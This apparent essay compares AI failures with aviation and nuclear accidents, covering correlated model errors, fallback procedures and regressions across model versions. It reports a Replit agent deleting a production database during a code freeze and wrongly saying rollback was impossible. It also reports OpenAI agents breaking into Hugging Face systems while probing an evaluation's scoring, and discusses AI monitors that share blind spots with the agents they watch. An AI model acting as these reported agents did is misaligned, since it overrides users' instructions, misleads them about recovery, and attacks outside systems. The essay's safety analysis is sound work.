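Luck can't explain all of the models' error in the real data. The Metaculus community had a mean squared error of 0.084, about half that of the models, so someone with the community's information could have avoided much of the models' error. All three models also overestimated the chance of "yes", by 7 to 14 percentage points. Averaging them would leave a bias of about 11 points, which isn't included in the formula for effective voices because the formula covers only random error.

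### Choosing a second opinion

These results suggest a rough ranking of which kinds of second opinion are most useful. The ranking is an inference, because the studies covered code, exam questions and forecasts, and none tested AI systems voting on real equipment failures.

| Second opinion | Errors it may catch | Errors it will often share |
|---|---|---|
| Another copy of the same model | Slips that vary from one run to the next | Misunderstandings that the model has every time |
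| Another model from the same developer | Some errors peculiar to one version | Errors from shared training data and methods |
| A model from another developer | More of the errors peculiar to one model | Errors on hard or ambiguous cases |
| A test or measurement that doesn't use AI | Any error that would change its result | Errors in evidence that it also relies on |

Systems from different developers can still make the same error if they all read one incident summary that leaves out the hot drain pipe. The vote would be more likely to catch the error if each model queried the raw telemetry separately, though they might still all check the same readings.

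Adding a fairly poor test can catch more errors than adding two more AI systems. If three systems are each wrong 5 percent of the time and share half of their errors, the majority is still wrong 2.7 percent of the time. If an engineer instead asks one system and then runs an experiment that misses one wrong diagnosis in ten, for reasons unrelated to the AI's error, only 0.5 percent of diagnoses will be both wrong and undetected. The experiment takes longer and may reject some correct diagnoses, so it suits decisions that can wait.

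People are also a useful check, but their errors aren't fully independent of AI's. Spiro found that human forecasters' average errors before ChatGPT's release followed much the same pattern across five topics as the models' errors. The models may have picked up these tendencies from human writing. But five topics are too few to establish this, and the resemblance disappeared in the smaller set of later questions.

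### Ten papers with one assumption

Shared errors matter just as much when people combine research findings. Suppose ten papers on whether a future AI model is safe all reach a favourable conclusion. Different teams ran different experiments, but all of them assumed that the model behaves in tests as it will in real use.

The following numbers are invented. Before reading anything, a developer thinks there is a 20 percent chance that the model is unsafe. If the assumption holds, a paper reaches a favourable conclusion 90 percent of the time for a safe model and 20 percent of the time for an unsafe one. There is a 10 percent chance that the assumption is false, in which case a paper reaches a favourable conclusion 90 percent of the time whether the model is safe or unsafe.

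| Favourable papers | Chance the model is unsafe, if each paper has a separate assumption | Chance the model is unsafe, if all share one assumption |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.0% | 7.0% |
| 2 | 2.2% | 3.5% |
| 3 | 0.7% | 2.7% |
| 10 | About 1 in 680,000 | 2.4% |

With one shared assumption, the last seven papers together reduce the risk by only about 0.3 percentage points. For two papers, the calculation compares how easily each kind of model produces the results:

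safe model: 0.9² = 0.81

unsafe model: 0.9 × 0.2² + 0.1 × 0.9² = 0.117

As more papers arrive, the term with 0.2 shrinks towards zero, but the last term stays at a tenth of the figure for a safe model. However many papers there are, they can't multiply the odds of safety by more than 10:

largest possible factor = 1 / (chance that the shared assumption is false)

The developer began with odds of 4 to 1 that the model was safe, so the best possible result is 40 to 1, which leaves a 2.4 percent chance that it is unsafe.

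An eleventh paper of the same kind would add almost nothing. If a team instead tests the assumption itself and reduces the chance that it is false from 10 percent to 1 percent, the largest possible factor becomes 100. The chance that the model is unsafe then falls to about 0.25 percent, so this one paper achieves more than the previous seven.

An important assumption may not appear in any of the papers, especially if the same AI model helped write them all. Reviewers could ask each team what would have to be false for its conclusion to fail, then compare the answers. Bowkis and colleagues' warning about combining results with related errors applies here, though the ten papers and the calculation are not theirs.

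### Measuring how often voters fail together

A team doesn't have to guess how independent its AI systems are. It can test them on planted faults and count how often two systems fail on the same one. Nogueira and colleagues compare that count with the number expected by chance:

expected joint failures = (failures of A × failures of B) / number of tests

If two systems each misdiagnose 15 of 300 faults and their errors are independent, they should both fail on an average of 0.75 faults. If they both fail on eight, the correlation between their failures is about 0.5. By the formula for effective voices, three systems with this correlation would be equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones. The formula was made for averages, so it is only a rough guide to votes. The systems may also share more errors on the hardest real incidents than on planted faults.

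The team should pay most attention to cases where the systems agree on a wrong diagnosis. In the example where each system errs 5 percent of the time, a diagnosis that all three gave would be wrong about once in 6,900 times if their errors were independent, but about once in 37 if half of their errors were shared.

Disagreement, by contrast, is informative even when the systems are highly correlated, because if they name incompatible causes, at least one must be wrong. A program that shows engineers only the majority answer hides the disagreement. It could also show the minority answer and the evidence behind it, so that the engineers can compare the raw readings as the technicians did for the A321.

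## Keeping a system safe without a correct diagnosis

Full emergency injection would have protected the core at Three Mile Island even if nobody had found the open relief valve. A fallback procedure likewise consists of actions that keep a system safe before anyone knows what is wrong. Pilots have one for unreliable airspeed readings, and the nuclear industry rebuilt its emergency procedures on a similar principle after 1979. Fallbacks could also protect people from a wrong AI diagnosis, but they suit some uses of AI much better than others.

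### Flying by pitch and thrust

A crew that can't trust its airspeed readings can still control its speed indirectly through pitch and thrust. Motion sensors measure pitch, the angle of the nose above the horizon, and the crew sets thrust with the engine levers, so neither depends on the probes that ice can block.

The reason this works follows from an equation in BEA's *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), the French investigators' account of Air France 447. In level flight the wings must support the aircraft's weight, so:

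weight = K × air pressure × lift coefficient × M²

K is a constant for the aircraft, and M is the Mach number, its speed as a fraction of the speed of sound. In level flight, pitch largely determines the lift coefficient. The crew knows the aircraft's approximate weight and altitude, so each pitch corresponds to one speed, and a table can list the thrust needed to hold it. Small errors in these estimates do little harm. For example, speed varies with the square root of weight, so a 4 percent error in weight causes only a 2 percent error in speed.

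Airbus's procedure at the time had four stages:

1. If the false speeds endanger the flight, the pilots set a pitch and thrust that they have memorised.
2. They make sure that the autopilot, the automatic thrust and the flight director are off. The flight director is a pair of bars on the display that show a pilot where to point the nose.
3. They look up more precise values in a handbook and hold level flight.
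4. They work out which source of airspeed is wrong.

Diagnosis comes last. The memorised values only have to keep the aircraft within safe limits while someone finds the right page.

### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, an Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris with 228 people on board. The captain was resting and two co-pilots were at the controls when ice crystals probably blocked the airspeed probes.

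| Time after the autopilot disconnected | Event |
|---|---|
| 4 seconds | The nose rises quickly and a stall warning sounds briefly |
| About 10 seconds | Both co-pilots have noticed that the airspeeds are missing or wrong |
| 46 seconds | The stall warning returns, and lasts for 54 seconds |
| Under 1 minute | The aircraft leaves the range in which it can fly normally |
| About 1 minute 30 seconds | The captain returns |
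| 4 minutes 23 seconds | The aircraft hits the sea |

The displays showed false speeds for between 29 and 61 seconds. During that time the pilots needed to do little, because the flight controls still tended to hold the aircraft level and only its roll needed moderate correction. Instead, the pilot flying pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed at up to 7,000 feet a minute, lost speed, stalled and fell.

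The co-pilots correctly recognised that they had lost their airspeed readings, but neither called for the unreliable airspeed procedure. BEA traces this partly to Air France's manual, which reserved the procedure's memorised actions for cases in which the false speeds "dangerously affected" the flight. Pilots generally took this to mean a risk of hitting the ground, and their training encouraged that interpretation because the simulator exercise took place shortly after takeoff.

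The exercise also produced no warning messages, whereas the real failure produced many. One gave a maximum speed. The aircraft's computers had detected that the measured airspeeds disagreed, but no message clearly indicated this. The co-pilot who was not flying read the messages aloud and found nothing in them that pointed to a procedure.

Because nobody started the procedure, the flight directors stayed on. Their bars disappeared and came back several times, and sometimes indicated that the pilot should raise the nose. The stall warning became misleading too. The computers discarded the angle-of-attack readings whenever the measured speed was below 60 knots, which silenced the warning during the stall. When the pilot lowered the nose, the readings became valid and the warning started again, and at least twice he responded by raising the nose.

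Another crew might well have done the same. BEA compared seventeen similar events and found that crews rarely called for the procedure, though some gave priority to controlling pitch and thrust. The airline, the manufacturer and the authorities knew about earlier losses of airspeed readings, but they considered the risk under control because a procedure existed and the earlier flights had not strayed far from their paths. Nobody had analysed why crews kept failing to use the procedure.

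BEA concludes that pilots have to rehearse memorised actions until noticing an anomaly is enough to trigger those actions, even before they understand the problem. Air France added a simulator session on unreliable airspeed that summer, including flight at high altitude. BEA also recommended that the European regulator study a dedicated warning for this kind of failure.

### Reactor procedures after Three Mile Island

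Before 1979, operators in a reactor emergency first had to decide which accident they had, such as a small leak or a broken steam pipe, and then open the procedure for it. If they identified the wrong accident, they opened the wrong procedure, much as the Lion Air 610 crew misidentified their problem and turned to the wrong checklist.

The NRC published new guidelines, NUREG-0899, in August 1982. According to NRC's *Review Procedures for the Evaluation of Procedures Generation Packages*, they were meant to help plants write directions for a broad range of accidents, including those in which several pieces of equipment fail. Industry groups first wrote general guidelines for each type of reactor. Each plant then described how it would adapt them and wrote its own procedures. NRC's *Task HF4* records that the agency audited this work at selected plants and inspected the new procedures at 28.

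The new procedures direct operators to watch a short list of critical safety functions and restore any that is failing. This is a simplified list for a pressurized water reactor:

| Function | What operators watch | Possible response |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the chain reaction stopped | Neutron count | Insert control rods or inject boron, which absorbs neutrons |
| Keep the fuel covered and cool | Temperature and pressure of the water | Inject emergency water |
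| Carry heat out of the reactor | Water level in the steam generators | Start another supply of feedwater |
| Keep radioactive material inside the containment | Pressure and radiation in the building | Close valves and cool the building |

The second function can be reduced to one number, the margin before the water boils:

margin = boiling temperature at the current pressure − actual water temperature

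Suppose the water is at 580°F, a round figure chosen for the example. Standard steam tables then give:

| Pressure | Boiling temperature | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| 2,155 psi | About 647°F | 67°F |
| 1,500 psi | About 596°F | 16°F |
| 1,200 psi | About 567°F | −13°F, so the water boils |

At Three Mile Island, the operators had both pressure and temperature readings, and the pressure was falling while the temperature held steady. A rule to keep injecting water unless the margin to boiling was comfortably large would have kept the pumps running, regardless of what the pressurizer level showed or whether anyone suspected the relief valve. This conclusion is an inference.

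However, different accidents can produce the same symptoms. For example, pressure falls both when a pipe leaks inside the containment and when a tube breaks in a steam generator, and both accidents require emergency water. With a broken tube, operators also have to isolate that steam generator and bring the reactor's pressure down, because radioactive water may otherwise escape outside the containment. *Methods for review and evaluation of emergency procedure guidelines*, a technical report written after the accident, raises this concern about shared symptoms but concludes that the new approach could in theory produce effective guidelines.

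Some plants kept a role for diagnosis. Colquhoun, Johnson and colleagues, in *Emergency Operating Procedures Based on Thermodynamic State*, describe two tracks for emergencies at Point Lepreau, a Canadian plant. Operators use a specific procedure if they recognise the cause and one exists for it. A general track covers cases in which critical safety parameters are outside their limits. This division seems sensible, because a correct diagnosis often leads to a better response and the general track still protects the plant when operators don't have one.

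Operators who follow procedures based on symptoms can avoid relying on a wrong theory of the accident, but they can still act on a misleading instrument. Under the procedures for boiling-water reactors, operators respond to events as the plant's instruments show them, according to Nuclear Engineering International. Fukushima's Unit 1 was a boiling-water reactor, and its gauge showed water above the fuel when there was none.

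### Four conditions for a fallback

These cases suggest that a fallback needs four things. The list is an inference from the accidents and doesn't come from either industry's rules.

- **A state known to be safe.** For an aircraft this is steady flight at a suitable speed. For a reactor it is shutdown with cooling, since a reactor without cooling can melt hours after the chain reaction stops.
- **A trigger that doesn't come from the suspect diagnoser.** A crew that has misunderstood the situation may also misjudge whether it is dangerous.
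- **Controls that still work.** Operators who know that a reactor needs water can't use an electric pump without power.
- **Enough time.** The time to notice, decide and act has to be shorter than the time before serious harm.

Three uses of AI meet these conditions to very different degrees:

| Condition | Cloud outage: revert or isolate | AI agent with live access: stop it | Mistaken safety assessment: don't release the model |
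|---|---|---|---|
| Safe state | Usually the last working version | Usually, unless the agent stops halfway through a change | Yes, for the risks of release |
| Independent trigger | Failed requests, measured from outside | A forbidden action, or an alert from a separate monitor | Possibly none |
| Working controls | If the outage has spared them | If people can cut off access without the agent's cooperation | Before release, and afterwards only if the developer still runs every copy |
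| Enough time | Often | Sometimes only seconds | Before release, if the developer is willing to wait |

### Reverting a cloud service

Cloud services come closest to the aviation model. Suppose twelve changes went live in the two hours before an outage, and one of them caused it. If engineers revert only the change that an AI system identifies as the cause, they have a 31 percent chance of undoing the right one, assuming the system is as accurate as the best model's first answer on MicroSS. If they revert all twelve, they are certain to undo the right one, and they can work out which one caused the outage after restoring service.

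The trigger can be equally simple. A small program outside the service could try to upload a file every minute and raise an alarm after three failures. The alarm doesn't depend on anyone knowing why the uploads failed, and an AI system's explanation can't influence it.

The previous version isn't always safe, though. It may be unable to read data that the newer version has written, or it may contain a security flaw that one of the twelve changes fixed. Isolating faulty machines can also overload the rest. If ten servers are each running at 85 percent of capacity and engineers isolate two, the other eight need:

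10 × 85% / 8 = 106%

They would then start to fail too. Engineers can prepare for both problems by practising the revert on a test copy and keeping enough spare capacity.

### The Replit database

An AI system can also be wrong about the fallback itself. In July 2025 the software entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was building an application with Replit, a service whose AI agent writes and runs code. He had declared a freeze on changes, but the agent deleted his production database, which held the application's live data. According to Fortune (2025), the agent stated in its answers that it had run commands without permission.

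Lemkin then asked about recovery. His posts on X, which the AI Incident Database and LatestLY reproduce, say that Replit had called a rollback "impossible in this case" and claimed that it had destroyed every version of the database. He wrote that Replit was wrong "and the rollback did work". Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion in a post and called it unacceptable. California Insider's *AI Coding Platform Deletes Entire Company Database, Then Denies It* reports that Masad also said the company had backups. The same article says Lemkin couldn't roll back the changes, but his own account is better evidence on that point, since he did the rollback.

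Neither man's posts establish that the agent intended to deceive, though some headlines called its claim a lie. The agent's later statements about having panicked don't settle whether it did, because a language model can produce such statements whatever caused the error. The claim fits the definition of a non-adversarial error.

This error could have made a recoverable loss permanent. The software engineer Jack Vanlightly points out that Lemkin got his data back by going against the agent's advice. Anyone who believed the agent might have started rebuilding the database by hand or let the backups expire.

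Lemkin could have consulted Replit's introductory documentation. The Stack, a technology news site, found that it described a rollback feature that covered database changes. That was good reason to doubt the agent, but not proof, because the documentation also described a rollback as affecting the "development environment", while the deleted data was in production. Trying the rollback was the surest check, but a cautious engineer would first save a copy of whatever was left, since a rollback discards everything after the chosen checkpoint.

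The freeze, by contrast, failed because it was only an instruction, and the agent could still delete the data. Masad said Replit had begun automatically separating development databases from production ones. If the agent has no access to production, the protection does not depend on the agent obeying or even understanding an order.

### How quickly someone can stop an agent

After its own problems with agents, OpenAI adopted a rule that resembles a fallback procedure. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern being raised, and that it sends likely violations of critical security boundaries to its safety, security and research teams. If the teams can't confirm within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity.

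The rule makes stopping the default when people are unsure. On Air France 447, the pilots had to decide that the flight was in danger before they used the memorised actions, whereas OpenAI's teams have to show that there is no danger to carry on. The teams don't need to know why the agent did what it did.

The two half-hours could add up to an hour, which is too slow for some failures. An agent that takes one action every ten seconds would take 360 actions in that time, and the agent on Replit needed only seconds to delete the database. Rules like OpenAI's suit harm that builds up gradually. For a single destructive command, software has to block it or ask a person to approve it before it runs.

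The trigger may not be fully independent either. Forlini (2026) reports in Fortune that OpenAI's new protocols use AI models more to monitor other models. A monitor with the same blind spot as the agent would raise no alert, and the 30 minutes would never begin. Simple limits, such as an alarm for any connection to an unapproved address, would catch fewer problems but wouldn't be affected by the models' misunderstandings.

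### A release with no warning sign

A mistaken decision to release a model is the hardest case for a fallback. If a flawed assessment leads people to believe the model is safe, there may be no symptom comparable to falling pressure or a failed upload to show otherwise, because the tests that should have revealed the problem missed it.

Developers can release a model gradually to give themselves a chance to see symptoms. In July 2026 OpenAI reported that an internal model built to work alone for very long periods had behaved in unwanted ways that existing tests had missed. Only a limited group was using the model, under monitoring. OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests based on what it had seen, strengthened the model and its safeguards, and restored access with the monitoring still in place. It acknowledged that test conditions will never perfectly match actual use.

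This approach works if the harm appears early, on a small scale and in a form that monitors recognise. A model that behaves well with a thousand users may still cause rare, serious harm with a hundred million. If a problem arises once in a million conversations, a trial of 100,000 conversations has about a 90 percent chance of showing nothing:

(1 − 1/1,000,000)^100,000 = 90%

The developer also has to remain able to stop the model. A company that runs a model on its own servers can switch it off, but once it publishes the weights, other people hold copies that it can't recall. The only dependable fallback is therefore to delay the release. If no symptom has appeared, the reason for delay has to be that the evidence of safety is too weak, and judging that evidence raises the problem of diagnosis again.

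### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

OpenAI has also stopped work on a larger scale. In July 2026 its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI says that immediately afterwards it paused research cluster runs in which its most advanced models could execute code. In August it announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for the latest models it intended to release. It kept its largest planned run on hold for longer.

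OpenAI says it used the two weeks to strengthen its research environments, test them against attacks, and extend its monitoring (statement in Constellation Research's *OpenAI*). These measures could reduce the danger from several possible causes, including some that OpenAI hadn't identified.

In the same statement, OpenAI said that it had slowed down to have time to meet its own standards for monitoring, alignment and security, which "must stay ahead of those risks". Because that condition concerns safeguards, OpenAI could in principle meet it without an explanation of the agents' behaviour. But staying ahead of the risks is a much looser test than a reactor's temperature margin. Outsiders can't tell from it when OpenAI has done enough, and OpenAI both pays for the delay and decides when to end it.

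### When stopping is costly or unsafe

One objection is cost. OpenAI says its new security standards brought great cost and delays to its research. Forlini reports an estimate that the computing for OpenAI's investigation of the Hugging Face attack alone cost between $4 million and $15 million, and OpenAI expects the new controls to add about 20 percent to the computing needed for parts of its training. Another objection is that rivals may carry on. *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (Axios, 2026) reports that in August Anthropic considered a pause on its most capable models unnecessary if it followed the safeguards in its own report. Both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public, which makes a delay more expensive.

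Cost alone doesn't show that stopping is a mistake. Stopping is worthwhile on average if:

chance that the alarm is real × harm prevented > cost of stopping

Suppose stopping a payments agent for an hour costs $2,000 and a real fault would cost $100,000. Stopping breaks even when the chance of a real fault is 2 percent, so it saves money on average even if 48 out of 50 alarms are false. The calculation leaves out that people learn to ignore alarms after false ones, as the captain of Aeroperú 603 did with the terrain warning.

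Stopping the agent can also do damage. A 5 percent chance of leaving a half-finished change that costs $50,000 to repair would add $2,500 to the average cost of stopping and raise the break-even chance to 4.5 percent. If an AI system helps to run a hospital or a power grid, stopping it could do far more damage than the fault would.

Aircraft in flight and nuclear reactors can't simply be switched off. A pilot who loses airspeed readings keeps flying at a fixed pitch and thrust, and reactor operators keep cooling the fuel after shutdown. Designers of AI systems can likewise prepare a reduced mode. An agent might still read data but lose permission to change anything, or it might finish the current payment and start no more. People would take over the essential work, which they can do only if they have practised it.

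Keeping a system safe without a correct diagnosis gets harder as companies rely on AI for more of their security. OpenAI expects models to do most of its security work soon, including defending against other models. If it then paused every model after an incident, it could shut down the models protecting its systems along with the one under suspicion. A workable fallback would have to cut off the suspect model's access while keeping other defences running. At least some of those defences should be simple software or people, since a defending model might share the fault that caused the alarm.

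## Whether lessons from one AI failure carry over to the next

A fallback procedure limits the harm from a failure, but preventing another one requires finding and fixing the cause. In aviation and nuclear power, the fix usually lasts because the same kind of probe or valve stays in service for years and fails in the same ways. AI companies can correct a mistake for every user at once, but they replace their models often, and a new version may make mistakes the old one didn't.

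### How aviation learns from an accident

Airliners carry crash-protected recorders that store flight data and cockpit sounds. Investigators use them to reconstruct events when nobody survives, as on Aeroperú 603, and to check survivors' memories. Recorded data also provided a check on Zewe's memory of the drain-pipe temperature at Three Mile Island. A large amount of data on that accident survived by luck. The NRC didn't require a special recorder, but Babcock & Wilcox had fitted one for the plant's start-up and never removed it.

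In the United States, the NTSB investigates aircraft accidents, while the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regulates the industry. The separation matters because a regulator's own decisions can contribute to an accident, as when the FAA agreed to leave MCAS out of the 737 MAX manuals. The NTSB also publishes its findings, so other airlines can learn from an accident. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) recommends a similar independent body for AI.

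Pilots, controllers and mechanics can report near misses in confidence to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA runs. Near misses are far more common than accidents and often reveal the same weaknesses, but somebody has to study them. Other crews had lost their airspeed readings before Air France 447, but nobody had asked why they weren't using the procedure for that failure, so a chance to learn from those incidents was missed.

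Once investigators know the cause of a failure, a regulator can order every operator of an aircraft type to make the same repair. The repair keeps working because the physics doesn't change. Ice that blocks one probe will block another of the same design in the same conditions. A probe that sheds ice well this year will still do so next year, unless it wears out or someone replaces it.

### The warning from Davis-Besse

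Even a lasting fix doesn't help people who never hear of it. In 1977, a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant, and the operators made the same mistake that operators later made at Three Mile Island. Babcock & Wilcox and the NRC both investigated the Davis-Besse incident, but neither told other plants what operators should do instead.

The President's Commission found that relief valves had already stuck open nine times at Babcock & Wilcox plants before the accident at Three Mile Island. The company didn't tell its customers about these failures or highlight them in its own training.

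At least three people recognised the danger more than a year before Three Mile Island:

- A Babcock & Wilcox engineer wrote in an internal memorandum that Davis-Besse might well have uncovered its core if it had been running at full power.
- An NRC official pointed out in January 1978 that operators were likely to do the wrong thing in this kind of accident.
- An engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public power company, analysed how the pressurizer level could rise while the pressure fell. Babcock & Wilcox, the NRC and an advisory committee on reactor safety all received his analysis.

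None of this led to a notice to the plants. The President's Commission concluded that the warning inside Babcock & Wilcox could have prevented the accident if the company had heeded it.

The NRC collected a great deal of information from plants but had no systematic way of looking for patterns in it. When it analysed incidents, it concentrated on broken equipment and gave little attention to serious mistakes by operators. If several plants had the same problem, the NRC could label it "generic", and then no single plant had to solve it before getting a licence. This made it easy to put off solving the problems that plants most needed to hear about.

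Davis-Besse also shows that experience with one part may not apply to its replacement. In June 1985, a pressure instrument there sent a false signal that closed the main steam valves and cut off the steam driving the last working main feedwater pump. The plant had installed the instrument in 1984 to replace one it had used since 1977, and seven years with the old instrument couldn't reveal a fault in the new one. AI companies have the same problem every time they replace a model.

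### Correcting every copy at once

A company that runs a model on its own servers can correct it for all users on the same day, though a bad correction also reaches all of them at once. Aviation has no equally fast way to correct a problem. For example, the static-port covers that the NTSB recommended after Aeroperú 603 protect an aircraft only if its maintenance crew uses them.

How long a correction lasts depends on where the developer makes it. This comparison is an inference from how AI systems work:

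| Where the correction goes | Example | What happens when a new model arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Software around the model | Remove an agent's access to the live database | It stays in force |
| Instructions to the model | Tell the model to compare the shop's log with the bank's record | The words stay, but the new model may respond to them differently |
| The model's weights | Retrain on examples of the mistake | The new model may lose it, unless the developer trains and tests for it again |

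Among fixes for AI failures, removing an agent's access is most like repairing an aircraft, because it works whatever the model outputs. Retraining is least like it, because the same weights produce all of a model's answers. A mechanic can replace a probe without altering the engines, but training that corrects one kind of mistake can change a model's answers on unrelated subjects.

### What new versions get wrong

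People who test search engines need to know how well each result answers a query. In *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026) had language models grade results from 0 to 3 and compared the grades with people's. They kept the instructions the same and changed only the model version. In one method, the model graded each result directly. In the other, it rated how well the text answered each of several questions, and the researchers derived a grade from those ratings.

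The table shows how often some of the models matched the human grade exactly on one of the two sets of queries:

| Update | Direct grading | Grading by questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini | 55.8% to 35.6% | 39.0% to 45.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 to 3.5 Flash Lite | 46.8% to 54.1% | 52.1% to 52.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 to Qwen 3 | 58.1% to 42.8% | 47.9% to 15.2% |
| Qwen 3 to Qwen 3.5 | 42.8% to 36.1% | 15.2% to 56.4% |

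The move to GPT-5 Mini made one method much worse and the other better. Qwen's question-based grading performed far worse in one version and recovered in the next. A team that had carefully tested its instructions on one version would have had to test them again on the next.

An AI model that is more accurate overall can still get answers wrong that an older version got right. Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite matched the human grades more often than version 3.1, but with direct grading it got wrong 5.7 percent of the grades that version 3.1 had got right. Random variation probably doesn't explain the changes in overall accuracy, because the share of exact matches barely changed when Yu and colleagues ran the Gemini Flash models three times each. Some of the grades counted as newly wrong may be defensible, since people can reasonably disagree about whether a result deserves a 1 or a 2.

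Multiple-choice, mathematics and coding problems leave less room for disagreement. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) used such problems to compare old and new versions of small open models from the Qwen, Llama, Mistral and Gemma families. Average accuracy rose by 4 to 20 percentage points in the five main comparisons. Yet on a set of short coding problems, each new version failed between 10 and 17 problems that the old one had solved. No old version had solved more than 125 of the problems compared, so every update lost at least 8 percent of the old version's correct answers.

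One of these problems is to count the collisions when n cars driving one way meet n cars driving the other way. Each car meets every oncoming car, so the answer is n², which is what Qwen 2.5 gave. Qwen 3 gave n(n − 1)/2, which for four cars each way is 6 collisions instead of 16.

Sheng and Lu also looked for a warning sign that an update had broken a particular answer, but none worked for every task and every update. On one multiple-choice test, when a broken answer was compared with an intact one, the new version was less confident in the broken one 82 to 85 percent of the time. But that figure covers only questions the old version got right, which the researchers selected using an answer key that engineers wouldn't have during an outage. Across all the questions, the figure was only 59 to 63 percent, and guessing would give 50.

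Neither *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (2026) nor *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) shows a repaired fault coming back. That would require one version that makes a mistake, a later one in which the developer has corrected it, and a third that makes it again. The closest evidence concerns harmful answers to hostile prompts. In the first study, Gemma 3 gave such answers more often than Gemma 2, and Gemma 4 gave them less often than either, although the researchers call this result directional because they ran each model only three times. In the second, updates brought both improvements and setbacks.

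The typical failure can also change. *Why Does the LLM Stop Computing* (2026) compared the problems that users reported with the original Qwen and with Qwen 2.5. Crashes made up 60 percent of the reports on the original. The share of reports about incorrect behaviour rose from 21 percent on the original to 40 percent on Qwen 2.5. These are shares of complaints, so they can't show whether incorrect behaviour became more common. But a team that had learned to watch for crashes would have been less prepared for the later version.

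Small losses can add up. Suppose a developer corrects 100 mistakes, and each new version loses 6 percent of the corrections that still work. After seven versions, the number left is:

100 × 0.94⁷ = 65

The 6 percent is close to the Gemini figure, but nobody has measured the rate for deliberate corrections. The developer can avoid many of these losses by turning each past mistake into a test, much like a planted fault, and running all the tests before releasing a new version. The tests should vary the details of the original case, because a new model may have memorized it.

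### How long a lesson stays useful

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found in 2026 that the leading model kept its lead for a median of about seven weeks. Babcock & Wilcox had 13 months to get its memorandum to Three Mile Island before the accident, enough time at that pace for eight leading models in a row. BEA's final report on Air France 447 appeared three years after the crash, enough time for more than twenty. An investigation of an AI error that took as long could describe a model that its users had replaced years earlier.

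These comparisons exaggerate how quickly lessons become outdated. A model can stay in use after a competitor outperforms it, and an organisation that has tested one version has good reason to keep it. Kim and colleagues found that models from the same company tend to make the same mistakes, so a new model may also share its predecessor's weaknesses. Shared mistakes make a vote between models less reliable, but they also make a lesson about one model more likely to apply to the next.

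### Investigating a model's mistake

An investigator who wants to reproduce a wrong diagnosis needs the exact version of the model, its instructions, all other input and the result of every tool it used. If the developer has withdrawn that version, the investigator can review a record of the case but can't rerun it. Even when the version is still available, a commercial service may not produce exactly the same answer again, because, as Yu and colleagues note, hidden differences in how a company processes requests can change the output.

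Asking the model to explain its mistake isn't enough, because it generates the explanation as new text from the records it receives, and that text may not describe what caused the original answer. Suppose the AI system in the imagined case at Three Mile Island says that it overlooked the drain-pipe temperature. The investigator can rerun the case with that temperature in the first line. If the system still concludes that the valve is shut, overlooking the reading can't be the whole explanation. Pilots and operators also misremember their reasons, but they were present at the event, while a model in a new conversation has no memory of it.

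The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents went beyond honest error, but it shows how much evidence an investigator may face. In its own report, published on 26 August, METR counted more than 70,000 messages and files that about 1,200 agents had exchanged. One person spending 30 seconds on each would need about 580 hours to read them all. METR reported that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the evaluation's scoring worked, rather than to steal the answers.

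With that many records, investigators have a strong reason to have an AI read some of them, but its summary might leave out a crucial message. They could check the AI's work by reading a random sample themselves. But as with planted faults, finding no mistakes in 300 messages would only put the error rate below about 1 percent, so the AI could still have misread up to 700 messages in a collection of 70,000.

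Access is harder to fix. The NTSB can legally compel companies to hand over evidence, while METR, a private organisation, depends on a developer's cooperation. Academic researchers have a similar problem. Sheng and Lu studied open models because their methods need values from inside the model, which closed services don't expose. Barkett and colleagues want outside evaluators who don't rely on developers for access or funding.

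### Lessons about organisations

When an AI developer replaces a model, it keeps many of the same managers, deadlines and habits. Barkett and colleagues argue that these can lead to disaster however capable the technology becomes. They build on the sociologist Diane Vaughan's study of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart after launch in 1986, killing its seven astronauts. Engineers had seen damage to the seals in the booster rockets after earlier flights, but each safe return made the damage seem more acceptable.

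Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance. People depart from a safety norm, nothing bad happens, and they gradually come to see the departure as normal. This can happen without anyone being reckless or dishonest. It seems to have happened at Three Mile Island, where the operators had got used to a drain pipe that ran hotter than their procedures allowed.

Barkett and colleagues identify four mechanisms behind this drift and claim that AI companies show all of them at once:

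| Mechanism | Earlier case | Claimed equivalent in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Production pressure | Engineers had to prove that Challenger was unsafe to launch | Competition makes safety work look like a delay |
| False assurance from success | Challenger's earlier flights had returned safely | A release without an incident counts as evidence for the next one |
| Structural secrecy (the division of work keeps information from the people who need it) | Safety information at Three Mile Island didn't reach people who could act on it | Safety researchers' concerns may not reach those who decide on a release |
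| Weaker independent oversight | Boeing employees did much of the FAA's safety analysis for the 737 MAX | Companies define and run their own safety tests |

The paper's account of Three Mile Island concentrates on the operators' informal ways of handling small faults. The warnings after Davis-Besse are arguably a clearer example of structural secrecy, because several people understood the danger but no operator heard about it. One of the paper's recommendations would have applied directly to those warnings. It would require companies to document every safety objection, answer it in writing and pass it up a reporting line separate from the managers under pressure to deliver.

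Barkett and colleagues acknowledge several weaknesses in their case. Full evidence of this kind of drift exists only after a disaster, so they can show that conditions at AI companies are consistent with it, but not that it is happening. The same staff departures and policy changes could also mean that the companies are learning. An engineer can inspect a damaged seal, but it is often unclear whether an AI model's odd behaviour is a warning at all. The AI field is also much more aware of its risks than NASA or Boeing was. Finally, the paper treats companies and states as if they worked alike.

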